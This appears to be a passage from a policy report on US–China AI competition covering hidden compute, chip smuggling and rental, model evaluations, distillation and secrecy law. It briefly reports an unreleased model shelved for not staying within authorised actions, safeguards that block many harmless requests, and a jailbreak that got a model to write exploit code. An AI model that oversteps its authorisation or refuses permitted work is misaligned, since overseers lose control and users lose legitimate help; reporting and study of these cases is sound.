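A developer can combine several data centres for one training run, and Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with only about 5,000 chips each might be able to do a large run together. Each site would draw about 5 MW, half the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. Twenty such sites would have as many chips as a single 100,000-chip site, which would be very hard to hide.

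The number of buildings to check also grows quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of the number of data centres above 1 MW worldwide ranges from 1,325 to 30,000. Hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges can use similar amounts of electricity. An investigator who found one of the twenty sites might reasonably conclude that it was too small to matter.

Companies have little reason to spread training across a very large number of small sites as long as big data centres are legal. Training this way is slower because data takes longer to travel between sites and the connections carry less of it. Scher and Thiergart expect an agreement against large training runs to change this, since anyone who broke it would want to avoid attention. The few enormous, visible sites used today are therefore a poor guide to how a state would behave under a ban.

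However, a count of chips would still show 100,000 missing if they were spread across twenty buildings instead of one. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips. More sites also need more staff and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggling makes the count less reliable, because a chip may leave the factory with proper papers and a known buyer before someone sends it to another country. Such a chip could be among the 15.7 million that Epoch AI traced to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how many smuggled chips their figures include.

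Chips are also hard to recover. Scher and Thiergart want governments to guard them about as seriously as nuclear material. Uranium gives off radiation that a detector can pick up, but a rack of AI chips is hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Inspectors would have to visit the registered data centre and check that a random sample of the chips was still there.

Under a US Commerce Department rule of November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). There is an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The same article reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. By comparing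 the two, officials may be able to spot a data centre that has imported far more chips than its electricity use can explain, though they would still have to rule out chips that are waiting for installation.

### Chips rented in third countries

A Chinese company can use American chips without owning or smuggling any, by renting time over the internet on chips in another country. A count of chips by owner does not reveal this, because it lists the rented chips under the data centre's owner, whoever uses them.

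In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about 3 GW of data-centre capacity in a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the beginning of 2024. Patel attributed a lot of this growth to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

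American export law was unclear about whether Chinese companies could rent computing power from advanced chips in other countries. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prohibited exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover chips whose computing power a Chinese company only rented. BIS had also advised that its regulations did not apply to the service of providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

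BIS published the rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule treats data centres that share work as one, and it covers access through an intermediary.

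Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. At the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses, an H100 scores 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800. Dividing 12 million by this gives about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that TechCrunch calculated. These chips would draw less than 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis suggests that a site of that size would be indistinguishable from an ordinary commercial building in satellite images, and even a good image would not show who was renting the chips.

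The rule relies on customer records instead. Exporters are expected to keep evidence that the data centre has checked who owns its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide it as a warning sign. The rule also applies to chips already installed. In May 2026, BIS (2026) had told bona fide operators that its guidance did not require them to stop using advanced chips. The Vanguard USA reports that operators already serving companies from the restricted countries now have 90 days to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that BIS will decide applications case by case, so some Chinese companies may be able to keep renting chips.

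If operators comply, the US government will learn more about which Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power abroad than about what they do with it. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that selects videos on a social network, but the same chips could train a language model. Someone has to check that customers who rent chips under the exemption use them only for recommender systems.

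The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress. According to National Law Review, BIS now says that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule took effect on the day it was published, although companies can still comment until 19 January 2027.

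## Can outsiders tell what a rival's unreleased models can do?

Outsiders can test released models, but they learn about unreleased ones mainly from leaks and from what the developer chooses to publish. In the few cases with public dates, OpenAI had a model for one to seven months before releasing it. The size of a rival's data centres gives only a rough idea of what its unreleased models can do.

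### Testing a released model

A foreign government is better off downloading an open-weight model than testing it through the developer's online service, where the developer can see the questions, change the model during testing or cut off access.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that it had set the model up correctly. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

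| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| FrontierScience: science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the American models in mathematics, where all three scored close to full marks. It did much worse on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has never published, so no developer could have trained a model on the answers. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

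To combine the results into one number, CAISI treats the models like students sitting the same exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the test results. On its published scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times as good. CAISI found that V4 Pro was at the level of the American model GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own tests had put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on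 which DeepSeek did badly.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models, and has tracked their skill in cyberattacks since 2023. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI staff gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and ten attempts at a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network. They estimate the break-in would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On the network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

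Testers have less freedom when they depend on the developer's service. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its launch on 16 July 2026 but before Moonshot published the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they ran only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated break-in, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of the target program in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average. Yet it had gone straight to the top of a widely watched public ranking for coding, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, so an outsider who followed only that ranking would have thought China had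 caught up.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the leading American ones mostly do not. Analysts therefore often use the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as a rough measure of China's lag behind the United States. The table lists recent estimates, including several collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The figures for GLM-5.2's lag in CAISI's tests come from comparing release dates.

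| Source | Published | Models | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight models | General | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
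| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

The estimates differ partly because the testers chose different tasks. The lag looks short on sets with a lot of school mathematics and long on sets with unpublished programming tasks. It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI measured a lag in cyber skills of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and a shorter one by July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* gives Epoch AI's later figure for GLM-5.3, which is towards the long end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests.

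Both governments also have an interest in the answer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one, and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", according to NIST, which houses CAISI. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. A 3% gap on a test that every model nearly passes could still mean a lag of many months. CAISI's figures deserve more trust than Lutnick's slogan because CAISI describes its method in detail, and anyone can download the same weights and repeat the public tests.

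A lag of six months compares models that developers have released, so China's best model may not be six months behind America's best. A released model shows the least that its developer can do, and AISI thinks its own results slightly understate even that, because its staff made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. Some Chinese developers also sell access to models without publishing the weights, but in the spring of 2026 those models were not obviously better than the open-weight ones. Epoch AI gave Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus 149 points on its general capability index and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 about 152, with wide margins of error.

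The American side of the comparison is incomplete too. CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only publicly released models, so it leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was offering only to selected users.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Outsiders therefore know that the model exists and why OpenAI held it back, but they cannot test it.

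Developers sometimes show part of what an unreleased model can do. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so a mathematician in Beijing can confirm that those proofs are correct without trusting OpenAI. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It also chose which results to publish, and outsiders cannot tell from a correct proof how many attempts failed, how much compute the model used or whether it is equally good at anything else.

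A few cases give an idea of how long developers have a model before they release it:

- **GPT-4:** OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the company's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), and released it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later.
- **o3:** Epoch AI's table dates the announcement to 20 December 2024 and the release to 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. OpenAI may have improved the model in between.
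- **GPT-6 Astra:** OpenAI was discussing the risks of the unreleased model in public by 7 August 2026, and began offering it to customers on 3 September, just under a month later.

The figures for o3 and GPT-6 Astra are minimums, because OpenAI had both models before it mentioned them. All three cases are OpenAI models that were eventually released. A developer that wanted to hide its best model would not announce it, so the true gaps are probably longer on average than these three. Even less is publicly known about Chinese companies. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launch, but outsiders can't tell from that how long it had used the model privately.

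These delays change what a lag between released models means. If American developers hold a model for *a* months before release and Chinese developers for *c* months, then

lag between the best internal models = lag between released models + *a* − *c*.

Suppose released Chinese models trail released American ones by six months. If American companies wait seven months before releasing a model and Chinese companies wait one, the real lag is twelve months. If the waits are reversed, there is no lag. Nobody outside the companies can say which case is closer to the truth.

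Even a friendly government with special access can be surprised. AISI often receives models before launch, and it can test versions without the safeguards that make the public version refuse to help with attacks. It spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on its first try in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results do not show how the models perform with their safeguards on. A Chinese evaluator with an ordinary account would therefore see less of what an American model can do. American evaluators do not face this limit with Chinese open-weight models, because they can remove the safeguards themselves.

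### Why compute is a poor guide to capability

A government that cannot test a rival's model might try to judge its capability by the compute available to train it. Capability and compute are related, but developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to efficiency improving by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the factor was about 4 a year and recalled that his team had estimated 1.68 in 2020.

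The uncertainty grows with time. Suppose satellite images show that a rival's data centre has not changed for two years. At the slow end of the interval, the same chips can now do what would have taken 3.3 times as much compute two years ago, and at the fast end, 28 times as much. That range is more than eightfold, wider than the sixfold range that came from not knowing the chip type and numerical precision.

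Developers also differ in how well they use compute at any given time. The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute alongside its capability index.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
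| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. General progress over the six and a half months between the two releases would explain only a factor of 2.5, even at the fastest rate in Ho and colleagues' interval. Some of the remaining gap may be error, since Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative. xAI may also have trained Grok 4 inefficiently. American companies say some of the Chinese figures are low because Chinese developers copied from American models.

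### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights. Distillation saves much of the work of finding good training examples, and the answers can include worked reasoning that would be expensive to get from human experts. Estimates of the compute used to build the weaker model don't include the compute used to build the stronger one.

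Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks*. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the three from internet addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

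Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attribution without its logs. Even if the attribution is right, the logs record only what the accounts asked, not how much the answers improved the Chinese models, which only the developers could measure. NDTV reports that some observers see Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply copy American systems.

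The test results offer only weak, indirect evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at the hardest attacks. That would make sense if American safeguards refuse such requests, since a developer copying the answers would collect few good examples. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into cyber skills, and neither AISI nor CAISI blamed distillation.

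If Chinese developers depend on distillation, an American company that keeps its best model private also keeps them from copying it. Ahmed reports that Anthropic introduced new defences against distillation in October, and that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as these and export controls take effect. A sudden slowdown in Chinese progress after the defences were introduced would be better evidence of dependence than anything published so far, though tighter export controls could also cause one.

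### What spies and defectors can add

A developer's employees may know things that no outside test can reveal, such as how an unreleased model scored and who is using it. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that intelligence officers should be recruiting sources on model performance, military uses and evasion of export controls, among other subjects. Mulligan is a former CIA officer writing in the agency's journal, but the views are his own. He thinks AI workers may be unusually open to recruitment because many are uneasy about their work. Some might cooperate to help one country win, while others care more about the danger of the technology and would want to hear that the recruiting country will handle it more safely.

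Reports from human sources are hard to check. Sources have long invented information for money, and Mulligan warns that AI makes this easier. A source could give a language model his colleagues' names, the structure of his office and his past reports, then ask it to write plausible new reports. He could run an open-weight model on his own computer so that no company saw the request, and add forged documents or photographs. Mulligan mentions an AI system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. The officer who meets the source may not know enough about AI to notice a technical mistake, which is one reason Mulligan wants all such officers to have basic training in it.

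An honest source can also be wrong. An engineer may know one model's test scores but not what another team is building, and the tests do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real work. A defector's knowledge goes out of date quickly. If companies hold models for one to seven months before release, someone who left half a year ago may be describing a model that is already on sale.

A source who brought out the weights would be far more useful than one who only described the model. The receiving government could run the model on its own servers and test it as CAISI tested GLM-5.2, without trusting the source.

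## Why do governments and companies keep frontier AI secret, and when do they disclose it?

Companies and governments talk fairly openly about theft as a reason for secrecy, since anyone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product for almost nothing. They are less willing to discuss some other reasons, such as hiding a weakness or avoiding criticism at home. Secrecy also has disadvantages, because a company has to show customers what its model can do, and a government can't deter a rival with a weapon the rival doesn't know about.

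### Reasons for secrecy

The public evidence that anyone has stolen frontier weights is thin. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, describes a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Gladstone's researchers heard of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, but Perrigo names neither the company nor the attackers. A court case gives firmer evidence of how AI secrets are stolen. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files on Google's AI chips and the software that runs them while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

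Companies also want to protect a commercial lead. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed customers only a summary of the model's intermediate steps. OpenAI listed competitive advantage among its reasons. The full steps would have made excellent training examples for anyone trying to copy the model by distillation.

Armed forces keep secrets so that an enemy has less time to prepare. The US Air Force flew the F-117, an aircraft that radar could barely detect, from 1981 but did not acknowledge it until November 1988. Soviet engineers therefore had seven fewer years to design defences knowing for certain that the aircraft existed. No comparable AI case is public, but this does not show that there are none, because a successfully kept secret would not be public.

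Secrecy can hide weakness as well as strength. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, when the country had only a handful that could reach the United States. Outsiders could not see the launch sites, so many believed him until American satellites photographed the country. Companies can hide weaknesses too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and copied details of its technology. OpenAI's executives told their staff but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government and had taken no customer data.

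A state may also exaggerate its weakness. Leaders of China's top AI companies have said openly that they lack computing power, and some have said they may never catch up, according to a former State Department official quoted by the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper also reports that Beijing has a history of claiming, in negotiations with Washington, to be behind to win concessions. American officials therefore cannot take such admissions at face value, even if they are true.

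The last motive is to avoid scrutiny at home. In 2017 Google took a Pentagon contract to help analyse drone footage and did not announce it. In an internal email that the New York Times later published, a senior Google scientist urged colleagues to avoid any mention of AI, warning that the press would use it to attack the company. Thousands of employees protested when they learned of the contract in 2018, and Google decided not to renew it.

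### Reasons for disclosure

Companies have to disclose something about what a model can do, because customers will not pay for it otherwise. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model was more capable than any it had made generally available and was the best on nearly every benchmark it had tested. Openness also helps with recruitment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that publishing research earns engineers respect and attracts talent.

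A company may also disclose information to influence the rules it will have to follow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. The scale is based on how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. To explain the scale, Anthropic described how its safeguards work and admitted that they deliberately block many harmless requests.

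Governments sometimes reveal weapons to make a rival spend money. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, points out that a rival may waste resources defending against a weapon it only partly understands. According to War on the Rocks, the United States used this approach successfully against the Soviet Union when it revealed the F-117 and the B-2 bomber. At the B-2's first public showing in 1988, the Air Force kept guests at a distance and showed them only the front of the aircraft, because the exhausts at the back revealed more about how it avoided detection.

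Governments sometimes also disclose information to reassure other countries. In May 2010 the United States announced that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads in its stockpile, partly to show that it was disarming. It did not reveal the warheads' designs or locations. Experts disagree about whether this kind of transparency calms an arms race.

### When does revealing a secret capability pay?

Some weapons work only as long as the enemy doesn't know about them, so a state that shows one to impress a rival may ruin it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces this problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world automatically if anyone attacks. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet told anyone about it.

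*Conceal or Reveal?*, a 2020 article by Green and Long in *International Security*, examines when states reveal military capabilities during long peacetime competition. Earlier scholars had mostly studied crises and wars, when a state has good reason to hide such capabilities. In peacetime competition, a state also wants to discourage its rival and keep its allies, and it can do neither with a capability nobody knows about. Green and Long find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability when the capability could be duplicated and when the rival may be unable to develop countermeasures.

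The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Let *G* be the political gain from revealing the capability and *V* its military value. Let *p* be how much disclosure raises the chance that the rival finds a countermeasure, and *s* the share of the value that the owner could restore by other means. Revealing the capability pays if

*G* > *p* × *V* × (1 − *s*).

Suppose a capability is worth 100, disclosure raises the chance of a countermeasure by 80 percentage points, and the owner could restore a quarter of the value afterwards. The expected loss is 0.8 × 100 × 0.75 = 60, so the political gain must exceed 60 to justify disclosure. If the rival could do little about the capability even after learning of it, and disclosure raised the chance by only 10 points, the expected loss would be 7.5.

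Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recounts that early Soviet submarines had to come fairly close to the American coast because their missiles had a short range. As missile ranges grew and Western tracking improved, the submarines stayed in protected waters near home. In 1986 the head of the US Navy announced that the Navy would attack them there in a war, but did not explain how it would find them.

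Holmes thinks this kind of partial disclosure is often possible. A navy can show that its missile can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the technical details secret. He also warns that complete secrecy can make a weapon less effective, because its users never practise with it in realistic conditions.

The argument is hard to apply to an AI system that can break into computers, because revealing the system is different from revealing a software flaw it finds. A single flaw is about the worst thing to reveal. Once the target learns of it, a patch can make it worthless, so *p* is close to 1, and the attacker can't restore that flaw. But if the model can find new flaws faster than the target patches old ones, *s* is high and the owner gives up much less by revealing that the model exists. The owner can also show what the model can do without using up a real flaw, by testing it on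 simulated networks, as in the tests AISI publishes.

The advantage also doesn't last long. In 2026 tests, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber skills. A rival could therefore soon search its own software with a comparable model, whether or not it had heard of the secret one. This lowers *p* and means that the owner loses less from disclosure, but also has only a few months to gain anything from it.

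### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, but it let only selected organisations use the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. By June, the group had grown to about 200, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *What Makes Fable 5, Mythos 5 Prized Assets Of United States* (2026). So rivals knew roughly what the model could do, but could not test it or use it to find flaws.

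Anthropic's announcement of Mythos caused alarm in Washington and Beijing, which prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI between the two capitals, officials told the Los Angeles Times shortly before Donald Trump's state visit to China. Green and Long say that revealing a capability can influence a rival, and Anthropic's published results did so, though nothing suggests that the company intended this.

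On 9 June Anthropic released two models based on the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

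Researchers at Amazon prompted the order by finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, cutting off foreigners' access did not keep this ability from China. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with the Amazon report could check its claim by repeating the test on those models. The government may also have been more worried about future jailbreaks than about this one.

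The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for what Anthropic called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). Bove (2026) reports that the group was made up of over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic also kept some of its own restrictions. The next version of its Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners on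 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Allies lost access along with everyone else, and some European lawmakers complained that Washington had a "kill switch". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that treating access as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say.

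### Secrecy law in the United States

American officials can control a model by limiting who uses it, as they did in June, or by classifying information about it. Presidents set most of the classification rules by executive order, and Congress makes separate rules for nuclear weapons. Under Barack Obama's 2009 order, officials can classify scientific and technical information at three levels if its release would damage national security. The government must also own the information, control it, or have had it produced on its behalf, so a company's research for its own products does not normally qualify. The order forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check whether they comply.

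Only people with a security clearance and a reason to know can see classified information. The US government investigates applicants' backgrounds and, with narrow exceptions, gives clearances only to American citizens. A classified project would therefore exclude many of the foreign researchers American AI companies rely on.

The US government can also stop private inventors from publishing. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency considers disclosure dangerous. About 6,000 of these orders have been in force in recent years. The law matters less for AI than that number suggests, because it mainly affects inventions that someone tries to patent. A company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets never has to describe them to the patent office.

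Nuclear law reaches further, making some information secret even if the person who thought of it has never worked for the government. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the strict controls of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

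In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after about six months, when another publication printed similar information. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that a chatbot that gave instructions for a nuclear bomb could break the same law, even if it assembled them from public sources.

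Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a similar category for AI. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, but think Congress would have to grant the power. They also expect the First Amendment to be an obstacle, because classifying research would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, which American courts seldom allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The government might therefore be able to stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but not stop its engineers from explaining how they built the model.

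For now, the US government relies mostly on developers' cooperation. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other trusted partners get them. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences. The government decides which models the scheme covers by testing their cyber skills, but those tests are classified, so a Chinese analyst may know that an American model exists and never learn how well it did.

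### Secrecy law in China

China's revised State Secrets Law took effect on 1 May 2024. It covers science and technology alongside defence and foreign affairs, and sorts secrets into three levels, as the American rules do. The revision added "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if they leaked. Government agencies decide the details of what the law covers, so an engineer may not know in advance whether officials will consider a result secret.

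The law also restricts people whose jobs involve state secrets. They need permission to go abroad, and limits on travel and new employment can continue for a time after they leave the job. Chinese officials have reportedly put informal travel limits on AI researchers too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Soon afterwards, The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees were required to hand in their passports. Neither report gives the number of people affected.

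Despite these laws, Chinese companies publish more about their best models than American companies do. Beijing wants businesses across the economy to adopt AI, and free models help with that. A company can also publish the weights of a commercial model without disclosing any work it does for the army.

### What developers have stopped publishing

In 2020 OpenAI published a 75-page paper about GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It gave the number of parameters (another word for weights), the number of layers and the sources of the training data. It also gave the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learned. With these figures a reader can estimate the training compute. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to adjust its weights afterwards, so

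training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Three years later, OpenAI left these figures out of its GPT-4 report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. The table applies the formula to the figures in five developers' reports.

| Model | Year | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Training compute (FLOP) |
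|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 175 | 300 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 | 780 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | Not published | Not published | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 405 | 15,600 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 | 14,800 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for each token. The two developers in the table that published parameter counts after 2022 also published their models' weights, which would have revealed the counts anyway. Google stopped giving the size of its main models in 2023, with PaLM 2.

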